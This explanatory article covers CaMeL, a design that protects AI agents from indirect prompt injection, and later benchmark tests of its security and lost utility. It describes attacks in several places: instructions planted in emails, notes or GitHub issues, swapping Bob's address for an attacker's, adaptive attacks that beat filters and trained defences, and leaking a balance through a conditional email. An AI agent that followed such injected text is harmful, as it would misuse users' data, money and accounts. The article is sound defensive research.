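# CaMeL, a system design that protects AI agents from prompt injection

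## What is prompt injection, and why were earlier defences not enough?

CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") is a way of building AI agents so that malicious text in an email, file or web page cannot take over their actions. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed it in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, as a defence against this kind of attack, which is called prompt injection. Simon Willison, who named the attack, wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" against it in two and a half years.

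An agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a user's request by calling tools, which are functions that search an inbox, read a file, send a message or pay a bill. The model only produces text. In the usual arrangement, which Willison (2023) describes in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the developer tells the model to write each tool request in a set format. Ordinary code around the model scans its output for that format, runs the tool and pastes the result into the model's next prompt. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

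Prompt injection is possible because the user's request and the body of a stranger's email are pasted together and reach the model as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Developers can label the parts, but whether the model treats them differently depends on its training. Willison compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but nobody has a dependable equivalent for language models.

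In a direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious instructions. CaMeL addresses indirect prompt injection, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as an attack that hides instructions in external content the model processes during a task. The attack comes from a third party, and anyone who can send an email or post a hotel review can try it. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which an attacker opened an issue with a specially written title on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a coding agent that read the title ran the attacker's code.

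### Control flow and data flow

A user might ask an agent to "send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". In the version that Willison reproduces from the CaMeL paper, the user adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes file. The agent has to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document from the drive and email it to Bob.

The control flow is which tools the agent calls, in what order and under what conditions. The data flow is how values move between those steps. Here, the document's name passes from the notes to the file search, and Bob's address passes from the notes to the email's recipient field.

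An attacker who can write in the notes file can change the agent's control flow by adding text that makes it take an extra step, such as forwarding the inbox. The attacker can also add text that makes the agent pick up the wrong address, so that it takes the same steps but sends Bob's document to a stranger. Someone who checked only which tools had run would not notice this second attack.

A simple rule forbidding agents from taking such values out of untrusted files would make this request impossible to carry out. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user requests by how much they leave to outside content. Some name the action and every detail. Others, like the request about Bob, name the action but leave a detail to a file. "Action-open" requests, such as an instruction to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, leave the most to outside content, because it determines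 the control flow as well.

### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence about these attacks comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank account, a Slack team and a travel agency, with 74 tools in all. The agent makes up to 18 tool calls for one task, and these calls change the simulated inbox or bank balance. The test cases pair each attacker goal with each user task in the same environment.

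| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs | Example of an attacker goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 | email a security code to the attacker |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | transfer as much money as possible |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | send a colleague a phishing link |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 | |

The first release had 27 attacker goals and 629 pairs. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used a later version with 949 pairs. All the added goals are in the workspace suite, which now contains well over half of the pairs and so weighs heavily in any overall average.

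The two most important measures are utility and attack success rate. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, and researchers report it both with and without an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Fixed code computes both by checking the state of the environment after the run, such as whether the money was moved or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

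Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that the attacker's text sits where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as in an email body or a file. But it can replace information the agent needs. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a user asks the agent to pay a bill that the injection has overwritten. No defence can complete that task, so measured utility under attack is somewhat too low.

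AgentDojo includes ready-made attacks, the best known of which is a fixed message telling the agent that it must do another task first. Debenedetti and colleagues built the benchmark so that others could supplement these with attacks aimed at particular defences, since almost any single attack is easy to block. For most later defences, however, the reported scores came from tests against fixed text.

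### Wording, filters and training

The simplest defences change the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text and tells the model to ignore instructions inside it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that it is the last instruction the model receives.

A filter is a second, usually smaller, model that checks tool results before the agent reads them and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. PIGuard, PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are classifiers of this kind.

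One defence is to train the agent's own model to resist injections. Meta-SecAlign, the leading example from 2025, adds simulated injections to the training data and trains the model to prefer answers that follow the user's instructions over those that follow the injection.

These methods do very well against fixed attacks. But a real attacker whose first email fails will write a different one, so Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to measure how well the methods work against attacks that adapt. In each of six rounds, a separate language model reads a ranking of earlier injections, analyses why the weak ones failed and writes a new one. Its only feedback is how often each injection succeeded. It has no access to the agent's internals and is not told which defence is running.

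On agents using GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% with fixed attacks to 28.0% with AutoDojo. The rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspect passages from the data. The increase depends on the agent's model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. A low rate may not be due to the defence, since the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

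The type of request helps to explain PIGuard's failure. The adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, and in 54.2% of action-open cases, such as when the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list. A malicious entry can look like one more item on the list, so a classifier trained to spot suspicious commands has little to detect. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also removed so much harmless content that they cut utility by a quarter to a half even when there was no attack.

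AutoDojo's attacker works on a small budget. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested what a determined attacker could do. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden content out of a model), using the method they thought most likely to work on each. Their automated attacks all repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

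Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In the new tests, attacks on most of them succeeded more than 90% of the time. Success rates against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, rose above 95%, and the rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

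These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues largely followed each defence's original test procedure, so the conditions differ. When attacking the filters, they also gave the attacker the detector's confidence score as feedback, which an outsider would often lack. They make the narrower claim that a defence is not robust if it fails against any adaptive attack, and their results amply support it.

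Training has improved a good deal since. Nasr and colleagues had pointed out that, for image classifiers, training on attacks helped only when the attacks were optimised during training. Chen and colleagues applied this approach to prompt injection. For each training example, an attacker model made 240 attempts against the current version of the model, and they trained the model on the best one. They then reused the collected injections to train a larger model. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts allowed per case, the attack success rate was 8.8%, against 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign on the same base model. Peng and colleagues, who score each token of the model's answer instead of the whole answer, report that the attack success rate fell from 94.0% to 9.0% on a test without tools.

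Commercial models have also improved. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones when the attack came through tools and external content.

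The remaining failure rate may be small, but it is measured only against attacks that somebody has tried. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose limiting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text. Such a limit would hold even when the model follows the injected instructions.

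### The Dual LLM pattern

The AgentDojo paper already included a simple limit of this sort. Before reading any outside data, the agent picks the tools it needs and loses access to the rest. An agent that has to summarise emails keeps the tool for reading them but loses the tool for sending them. With GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. The limit cannot help when the task needs the same tools as the attack, as happened in 17% of the paper's cases. The request about Bob has this problem because the agent must be able to send email.

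In April 2023, Willison had proposed a more thorough separation that he called the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the agent between two models. The privileged LLM (P-LLM) receives the user's request, selects the actions to take and can call tools, but never receives untrusted data. The quarantined LLM (Q-LLM) processes untrusted data and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

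For Bob's document, the P-LLM first requests the meeting notes. The controller fetches them, stores them under a name such as $VAR1 and tells the P-LLM only that the step is complete. The P-LLM then requests the email address in $VAR1. The controller passes the notes to the Q-LLM and stores its answer as $VAR2. After similar steps for the document, the P-LLM instructs the controller to send an email to $VAR2, and the controller fills in the real address when it sends the email. The P-LLM handles only the variable names. If the notes contain an instruction to empty the inbox, only the Q-LLM reads it, and the Q-LLM has no means of carrying it out.

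Willison's one exception was that the P-LLM may receive output that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the P-LLM removes the protection. It also does not help a user who has been tricked into pasting the attacker's text into the request.

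The CaMeL researchers found a further gap, which Willison said was new to him. The P-LLM's plan for Bob's document stays correct, but the Q-LLM has to read the notes to find the address, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller stores that address as $VAR2 and sends the document to it, without making any unplanned tool call. In the terms of *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), isolation protects the plan's control flow but may leave an attacker free to change the data passed to a correctly chosen tool.

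How much harm this does depends on where the important values come from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss at a known address. A malicious calendar entry can garble the body of the email but cannot redirect it, because the address doesn't come from the calendar. In Bob's case, the address comes from a file that someone else may have edited. CaMeL keeps the two models but also records where each value came from, and it checks that record before sending the email.

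## How does CaMeL work, and what does it guarantee?

In CaMeL, the P-LLM writes the whole task as a short program before the agent opens any email or file, instead of requesting one step at a time as in the Dual LLM pattern. The P-LLM sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools.

### The program and its interpreter

The program is written in a restricted version of Python. The CaMeL researchers chose Python because language models already write it well. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the restricted version leaves out features that make a program's path hard to predict, such as open-ended "while" loops. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that the programs CaMeL produced for AgentDojo tasks averaged 52 lines, five tool calls and about four conditional branches.

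The P-LLM has to write code for handling a tool's output without seeing any output. An ordinary agent can look at search results before deciding what to do with them, but the P-LLM must know in advance whether the search returns one email or a list, and what each field is called. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include this information, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added it before testing CaMeL, as the original researchers had done.

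An interpreter then runs the program and makes all the tool calls, as the controller does in the Dual LLM pattern. It breaks the program into a tree of operations and carries them out one by one. CaMeL uses its own interpreter because its security checks need a record of where each value came from, which the standard Python interpreter doesn't keep.

If the program fails, the P-LLM receives an error message and tries again. The message can contain text from an untrusted file, so CaMeL censors it first. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that this censorship has no formal guarantee. They also warn that an agent that gets stuck partway through a live run may repeat actions it has already taken.

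### The quarantined model

The program calls the Q-LLM the same way it calls a tool. It passes the untrusted text, a question about that text and the type of answer it needs, such as an email address or a date. As in the Dual LLM pattern, the P-LLM never sees the answer.

The required format limits what an attacker can do. When the program needs an address, planted text can still make the Q-LLM return a wrong one, but not a paragraph of instructions. An attacker can do more when the output is free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that if the Q-LLM drafts a reply, an attacker may get it to include private data or a new injection aimed at the user's coworkers.

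### Capabilities and policies

The interpreter attaches a tag, called a capability, to every value in the program. The "Sources" part of the tag records where the value came from, and the "Readers" part records who may see it. Anything that came from the user counts as trusted. Whether a tool's output is trusted depends on the tool and sometimes on the item. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar event, whose readers are the user and the people invited. Its description is trusted only if the user wrote it.

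A new value inherits the capabilities of the values that went into it. If the program combines text from two documents, the result has the sources of both, and only people allowed to read both documents may read it.

A security policy is a short Python function that applies to a particular tool. Before each call to that tool, the interpreter gives the policy the arguments and their capabilities, and the policy allows or denies the call. The policy for changing a bank password allows the change only if the new password came from the user. A policy can use both parts of the capability. For example, Garby and colleagues built an agent whose policies are a simplified version of CaMeL's. Its policy for sending money requires that the recipient is trusted and is allowed to read the payment's amount, subject and date. Developers can also have the agent ask the user to approve a doubtful call instead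 of refusing it.

Someone has to write these policies by hand. For AgentDojo, the CaMeL researchers had to write 28 policies for tools that change something, such as a bank balance, and decide how to tag the outputs of the other 46 tools.

### A reminder for Bob

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The P-LLM might write this program, adapted from one that Willison gives:

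```python
message = get_last_email()
bob = ask_quarantined_llm("What is Bob's address?", message,
                          answer_type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=bob,
           subject="Tomorrow's meeting",
           body="A reminder that we are meeting tomorrow.")
```

In Willison's account, the policies always allow the agent to read email but allow it to send email only to trusted recipients.

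In the harmless case, the first line fetches the email, and the interpreter tags it as untrusted. On the second line, the Q-LLM reads the email and returns bob@example.com. The interpreter gives this address the same tag because it came from the email. On the third line, the subject and body are trusted because the P-LLM wrote them. The policy then checks the recipient. If the user has listed bob@example.com as a known contact, the reminder goes out; otherwise, the agent asks the user to approve it.

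An honest email can still lead to an interruption, because the tag shows only that the address came from an email, not whether the address is correct.

An attacker might instead try to change the message. Garby and colleagues tested this with a postscript in which Bob appeared to report a family emergency and ask for a cancellation note in place of the reminder. An undefended agent using GPT-4o sent the cancellation. Their CaMeL-style agent, which used GPT-5.2, sent the correct reminder. The newer model might have resisted the postscript anyway, but the design did not depend on that, because the P-LLM had already written the subject and body, and the program used the Q-LLM only to find an address.

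A more dangerous postscript would give the attacker's address as Bob's new one. The Q-LLM may well return that address, which is in the right format. Willison's policy would stop the email or ask the user about it. But the policy in Garby and colleagues' example would let the reminder go to the attacker, because it checks only that the subject and body are trusted. They say explicitly that they guarantee nothing about the recipient.

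| What the email contains | Policy that checks the recipient | Policy that checks the subject and body |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's real address | sends if Bob is a known contact, otherwise asks | sends |
| Bob's real address and a request to cancel | sends the original reminder if Bob is a known contact, otherwise asks | sends the original reminder |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | asks or refuses | sends the reminder to the attacker |

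A policy that checks a document's readers can sometimes distinguish the correct address from an attacker's. In the earlier example, the user wanted to send Bob a document, and his address was in the meeting notes. The policy can require that the recipient already be one of the document's readers. If the owner has shared the document with Bob, his address passes and the attacker's fails, even though both would have come from the same notes. Foerster and colleagues describe a policy of this kind. Such a policy doesn't help with the reminder, because its text is new and has no list of readers.

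### Control-flow integrity and data flow

CaMeL's first guarantee is control-flow integrity. In systems security, this means a program can follow only the paths that a policy defined in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the idea to agents by requiring every tool call to stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. If the plan contains no call that deletes emails, nothing the agent reads can add one.

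Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's existing paths the program takes. Suppose the program uses the Q-LLM to check whether an invoice is due, and pays it if so. A forged invoice may trigger the payment, but it can't make the agent change the bank password.

The guarantee also holds only for tasks that the P-LLM can plan without reading untrusted data, which rules out action-open requests such as working through a to-do list. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from reading.

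CaMeL's second guarantee, which covers data flow, is that a value reaches a tool only if that tool's policy permits it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent without tags that plans to send a reply written by the Q-LLM. An injection makes the Q-LLM quote the user's notes in the reply, and the agent sends it as planned. With CaMeL's tags, the reply would inherit the notes' list of readers, and a policy could block it.

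A program can also leak information about a secret without sending the secret itself. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that emails the word "rich!" to an attacker only if the user's bank balance is above some threshold. The email's arrival tells the attacker that the balance is above the threshold. Tags that tracked only the email's contents would miss this leak, so CaMeL's interpreter also considers the condition that led to a call. It blocks this email, but Garby and colleagues found less direct versions that get through.

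The second guarantee depends on how good the policies are, as the reminder to the attacker's address shows. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore call an agent "CaMeL-secure" under a particular set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and the system enforces those policies on every tool call. If the set is empty, the definition requires only control-flow integrity. Both they and Foerster and colleagues ran their experiments without policies, so their results test only the first guarantee.

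*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard called data-flow integrity. Untrusted data must not influence which branch of the plan runs or determine any argument that matters for security. CaMeL meets this standard only where somebody has written policies that require it.

### In what sense is the protection provable?

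CaMeL's control-flow integrity is provable in the sense that it follows from the way the system is built, whereas filters are supported only by test results. The P-LLM never receives untrusted text. The interpreter makes only the calls in the program, and it treats the Q-LLM's answers as data, never as code. If all this is true, no injection can add a tool call, however cleverly an attacker words it.

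CaMeL's guarantee depends on the system being built correctly. A bug in the interpreter could lose a tag, and a developer could mark a tool's output as trusted when strangers can write to it. A tool that can cause harm might have no policy, or one that checks the wrong argument. Like the Dual LLM pattern, CaMeL also offers no protection if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request.

The CaMeL researchers did not formally verify their system. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the original paper listed this lack of formality as a limitation to address in future work. According to Garby and colleagues, the paper called formalisation a "crucial direction". They add that, in effect, only the interpreter's Python code defines CaMeL's tracking rules, which makes the rules hard to audit.

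Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a formal guarantee for it, called noninterference, using Lean, a program that checks proofs. Noninterference means that untrusted inputs cannot affect any value that the language labels as trusted. The theorem compares two runs of a program that differ only in their untrusted inputs. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, it compares the probabilities of the possible results. In the reminder example, this means that no email can alter a subject or body that passes the policy check.

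The theorem allows untrusted input to affect whether a program finishes, so an attacker may still be able to stop a task. A program can also deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted, which removes the protection for that data. The proof covers Garby and colleagues' own interpreter, not CaMeL's.

### A benefit for privacy

The P-LLM plans the task and writes the code, so it has to be a capable model and will often run in the cloud. The company that runs it receives the user's request but doesn't need to see the emails, files or other data that the tools return, because CaMeL keeps that data away from the P-LLM.

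The Q-LLM does have to process that data. In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL researchers suggest that a smaller model could do this, because extracting a value is probably easier than writing a plan. A smaller model would be faster and cheaper, and could run on the user's computer. If the Q-LLM runs on the same provider's servers as the P-LLM, the provider still sees the emails.

Garby and colleagues used the same model in both roles and did not test whether a smaller Q-LLM would be good enough. Zingrillo and colleagues used a small one in a related design for agents that operate websites. GPT-5 wrote the plans, and a 7-billion-parameter model running on the researchers' own hardware read the screen.

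## How does CaMeL score on AgentDojo, and do later tests agree?

In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL researchers wrote that their design "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests mostly support this for security, but they found much larger losses in utility than the original headline figures suggest.

### The original result

According to Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a summary of the original paper, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 300 to 0.

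Some sources also give a figure of 67%, including aimodels-fyi in *New Security Layer Blocks AI Prompt Injection Attacks with 67% Success Rate*. This is the share of tasks completed, although the title suggests it is the share of attacks blocked. The 67% and the 84% probably come from different versions of the paper, so comparing them would be a mistake.

The loss of utility also depends on the model. For GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* repeats the CaMeL researchers' own figures of 53.6% utility and no successful attacks, because its team could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results. In the team's own run, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 83.0% of tasks. That gap is about 29 points rather than 7, but the two numbers come from separate experiments, and CaMeL's has a margin of error of almost ten points. Under attack, the undefended agent's utility fell to 50.0%, presumably because the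 injections distracted it from the user's task, while CaMeL's was 54.5%.

### The AutoDojo re-run

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, including CaMeL, with AutoDojo. They used the CaMeL researchers' code and security policies, and ran both AgentDojo's fixed attack and their own adaptive attack on five models. The tests covered the banking, Slack and travel suites, with 57 user tasks and 389 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. They left out the workspace suite because its long documents overwhelmed the agents. In 52.9% of workspace cases, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, which would have given the adaptive search little useful feedback.

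Each cell shows the result without CaMeL, then with it.

| Model | Utility with no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 26.3% | 58.6% → 0.0% | 52.4% → 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% → 52.6% | 6.9% → 1.8% | 8.7% → 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% → 28.1% | 50.4% → 0.3% | 34.7% → 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% → 38.6% | 22.6% → 0.8% | 16.5% → 0.5% |
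| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% → 40.4% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 1.8% → 0.5% |

CaMeL was the most secure of the ten defences overall, and rewriting the injections made almost no difference. Ma and colleagues expected this, because CaMeL does not work by recognising malicious wording. But the adaptive attack was not a severe test of CaMeL, because it learns from injections that succeed, and hardly any succeeded against CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues, whose stronger attacks broke most of the defences they tried, did not test any defence of CaMeL's type.

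CaMeL reduced utility by 25 to 51 percentage points, the largest loss of any defence on four of the five models. On the fifth, GPT-5.4-mini, the filter PIGuard and two other defences reduced it more.

CaMeL's benefit depends heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted nearly all the fixed attacks without any defence, so adding CaMeL left their measured success rate unchanged, while utility fell by 30 points. On such a model, CaMeL adds a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet, but a benchmark cannot quantify that guarantee.

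Ma and colleagues ran each test once. With 57 tasks, a single task changes utility by almost two points, so small differences between models mean little. The drops in the table are far too large to come from chance variation between runs.

### The successful attacks in travel

Attacks on CaMeL succeeded only in travel, and not in banking or Slack. In travel, the fixed attack worked in seven of 140 cases (5.0%) on GPT-5.4-mini and less often on the other models.

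The most likely reason is an attacker goal that CaMeL was not designed to stop. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) points out that one of the seven travel goals is only to get a sentence into the agent's final answer. The agent can do this without calling a tool, so there is no call for a policy to block. This goal accounts for 20 of the 140 travel pairs.

In one of the travel tasks, the agent must check the reviews of a Paris hotel. A program for this task might show the user the reviews, including any sentence an attacker has planted in them. AgentDojo could then count the attack as a success even though the agent followed its plan. Aktagon similarly describes the few successes in the original tests as "text-to-text attacks" outside CaMeL's threat model (the set of attacks it is meant to stop). Ma and colleagues do not break down the successful attacks in their travel tests by goal,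 so applying this explanation to their results is an inference.

### Where the utility goes

Ma and colleagues' results for each suite suggest that CaMeL loses tasks for at least two reasons. The cells again show utility first without CaMeL, then with it.

| Model | Banking | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.3% → 43.8% | 76.2% → 28.6% | 65.0% → 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.5% → 43.8% | 95.2% → 42.9% | 70.0% → 70.0% |
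| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% → 37.5% | 81.0% → 23.8% | 60.0% → 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 93.8% → 37.5% | 95.2% → 19.0% | 80.0% → 60.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.3% → 43.8% | 95.2% → 23.8% | 55.0% → 55.0% |

On travel tasks, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost none of their score, while GPT-4o-mini lost almost all of it. Most of these tasks state exactly what the user wants, such as the best-rated French restaurant that opens on Sundays. That makes the plan easy to settle in advance, but the model still has to write code that filters and sorts the results correctly, which is probably where GPT-4o-mini failed.

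On the Slack tasks, every model lost at least 47 points. None of the 21 tasks includes all the information the agent needs. One asks the agent to invite a new colleague, Dora, whose email address is on her website. That address is untrusted, so a strict policy would block the invitation no matter how good the programming was.

Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on the banking suite. Their own agent, which always enforces its simpler policies, did about as well as CaMeL without its checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Much of the loss in banking may therefore come from CaMeL's particular policies. A utility figure for CaMeL means little unless readers know whether the policy checks were on.

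CaMeL's utility also depends on the output formats that Peters-Gill and colleagues added to AgentDojo's tool descriptions. They consider adding them a small, one-time task that is part of any proper installation. A re-run without these formats would understate CaMeL's utility.

The choice of suites does not explain the low scores. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on all four suites, and it completed 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%) when there was no attack. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. The paper's own defence completed 59 tasks, but four attacks succeeded against it.

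Many of these comparisons come from researchers presenting their own defence, who have less reason to get the best results from CaMeL. But they used its released code, and separate teams got similar enough results that careless testing is unlikely to be the full explanation.

### Small models

Xu and colleagues tested CaMeL on 15 models that anyone can download. Thirteen were small models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, which people might run on their own computers. Each model served as both P-LLM and Q-LLM, with the original policies switched on.

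Excluding the travel goal that needs no tool call, only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, 17 of them with a single model, LFM2.5-2.6B. The team also attacked the data flow by planting a second file, email or other record under the name the user had given. CaMeL picked the attacker's record and acted on it in two of 104 cases, compared with 49 for an undefended agent.

Without an attack, agents using CaMeL averaged 24.9% utility, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. The P-LLM often failed to write a program that ran. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, even after up to ten repair attempts. Granite-4.2-8B had the highest failure rate, at 68%, and typically returned no code. Its attack success rate was zero, but it completed fewer than 10% of tasks, which left attacks little chance to succeed.

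Gemma-4-12B failed to produce a working program in only 3.3% of runs, yet its utility still fell from 81.4% to 53.6%. Some of its working programs must have done the wrong thing or been blocked by a policy.

Larger models did not reliably do better either. Across all 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's general capability and how often its programs failed to run. Ma and colleagues also got mixed results, with DeepSeek-v4-Flash having the highest utility without CaMeL and the largest loss with it. However, all five of their models are the cheaper versions in their families, and Peters-Gill and colleagues saw smaller losses with stronger models in tests with several agents. Results from cheaper models may therefore overstate how much utility the best current models would lose with CaMeL.

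Xu and colleagues propose a defence called CapLite. Before reading any data, the model lists the actions that will change something, rather than writing a program as in CaMeL. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request includes the recipient, amount and every other detail that decides whom or what the action affects. No attack succeeded against CapLite in the same 13,935 cases, and its average utility under attack was 29.0%, close to CaMeL's 27.2%.

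CapLite's simpler design makes it less flexible than CaMeL. If Bob's address is in the meeting notes, CapLite has to ask the user to confirm it. Unlike a CaMeL program, it also cannot repeat a step for every item in a list or choose between actions based on what it finds. On Gemma-4-12B, which writes programs reliably, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack and CapLite completed 42.0%.

### AgentDyn

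AgentDojo favours CaMeL in one respect, because few of its tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six out of 97. Their paper, *AgentDyn*, introduces a benchmark in which every task requires such a change. It has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 attack cases. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

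CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the 12 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 61.7% and 71.7% of them without a defense. Its attack success rate was also zero, but this is not evidence of security because the agent never finished a task.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to CaMeL's fixed plan. In one scenario, the agent tries to make a payment, and the bank replies that payments over $500 require a one-time password sent by email. An ordinary agent reads the reply and opens the inbox. CaMeL's program can include this step only if the P-LLM had the rule when it wrote the program. The user needs the agent to follow the bank's instruction, but CaMeL is built to ignore instructions in outside data.

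DRIFT, a defence that also starts from a plan but lets a model approve departures from it, had 30.0% utility on GPT-4o, with an attack success rate of 0.8%. Some of the AgentDyn researchers had also developed DRIFT. Every AgentDyn task was designed to require replanning, so the benchmark shows an extreme case, while AgentDojo's tasks are near the opposite extreme. How much utility a real user would lose depends on how many of their requests require replanning.

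The setup might also partly explain the score of exactly zero on every model. Ma and colleagues chose not to run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would need extensive new policies for each suite. Missing policies or incomplete tool descriptions could have stopped some tasks that a fixed plan might have handled.

### Tokens and time

CaMeL also uses more tokens than an ordinary agent, because the P-LLM writes a program instead of a short tool request. Aktagon reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent in the original tests.

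Xu and colleagues, who tested mostly small models, measured an average of 93,700 tokens per run for CaMeL, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent and 17,100 for CapLite. Much of the difference came from failed programs, since every repair requires another call to the model. CaMeL used a little under twice as many tokens as the undefended agent with Gemma-4-12B, which rarely needed repairs, and about nine times as many with Ministral-3-8B. In one run with the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, CaMeL made 30 model calls without executing a single tool, although the user had only asked it to read a web page.

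*ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than filters and defences that change the prompt, and attributed this to the length of CaMeL's programs.

### Policies and approvals

Benchmark scores don't measure the work that CaMeL creates for people. In a passage of the original paper that Willison quotes, the researchers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain security policies. Every new tool may need a new policy, and a change to an existing tool can make its policy wrong. Willison says asking ordinary users to think about this makes him "deeply nervous". He still has trouble with the permission system of Amazon's cloud service after two decades in application security.

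The defence Progent lets the agent's own model write the rules. In Xu and colleagues' tests, these rules were loose enough to let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, yet strict enough to cut average utility from 59.4% to 43.8%. Stronger models might write better rules, but the agent's security would again depend on a model's judgement.

CapLite derives its rules from the tool descriptions by a fixed procedure. For example, it classifies a tool as read-only if its name begins with "get" and as making changes if its name begins with "send". The procedure classified all 74 AgentDojo tools correctly. The resulting rules are less precise than CaMeL's and don't consider who is allowed to read a document, but nobody has to write them for each tool.

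Asking the user to approve doubtful calls can also cause "user fatigue", which the CaMeL researchers list among the difficulties. People who constantly receive such requests may start to approve them all without reading them, and an attacker needs only one careless approval. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged.

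AgentDojo has no human user, so it cannot measure user fatigue. CapLite's results give a rough idea of how often a strict rule makes the agent ask for confirmation. In 123 of 1,455 runs without an attack, or about 8%, the agent asked for confirmation and then failed the task. Some of those tasks would have succeeded with a user present, and the same may be true of some of CaMeL's failures.

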